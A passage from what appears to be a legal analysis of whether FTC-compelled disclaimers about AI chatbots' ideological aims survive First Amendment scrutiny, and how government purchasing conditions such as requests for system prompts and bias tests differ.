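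The FTC's proposed disclaimer about ideological aims is at least as hard to defend as a bias assessment. The three groups call it a profession of belief and compare it to compulsory flag salutes and loyalty oaths, which the Supreme Court has rejected. They also cite a 2015 appeals court ruling that objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself".

*Zauderer* arose from deceptive advertising, and the FTC can reasonably reply that since the government may ban a misleading advertisement outright, it may also order a factual correction. If a company promised neutral answers and secretly told its chatbot to omit the Indiana ruling, the agency could probably make it withdraw the promise or disclose the instruction. "We instruct this chatbot not to cite that ruling" would be a factual disclosure. But the proposal comes much closer to making companies accuse themselves of putting ideology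 before accuracy, and it applies even to companies that have promised nothing so specific.

### When the government is the customer

A purchasing condition is easier to defend because the government is choosing a product for its own use, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. Even the three groups accept that this reasoning may justify the order on "woke AI". An agency can therefore ask a vendor for system prompts and political-bias tests that a state might not be able to demand from every developer. The vendor also usually gives them to the agency without having to publish them.

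The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. It can more easily justify a condition on the model an agency uses than one that controls the chatbot a company sells to everyone else. Officials also may not use contracts to punish a company for its speech, as a California court found in one of Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon. The stricter tests would also apply if the FTC enforced a vendor's contractual promise of neutrality as an advertising claim.
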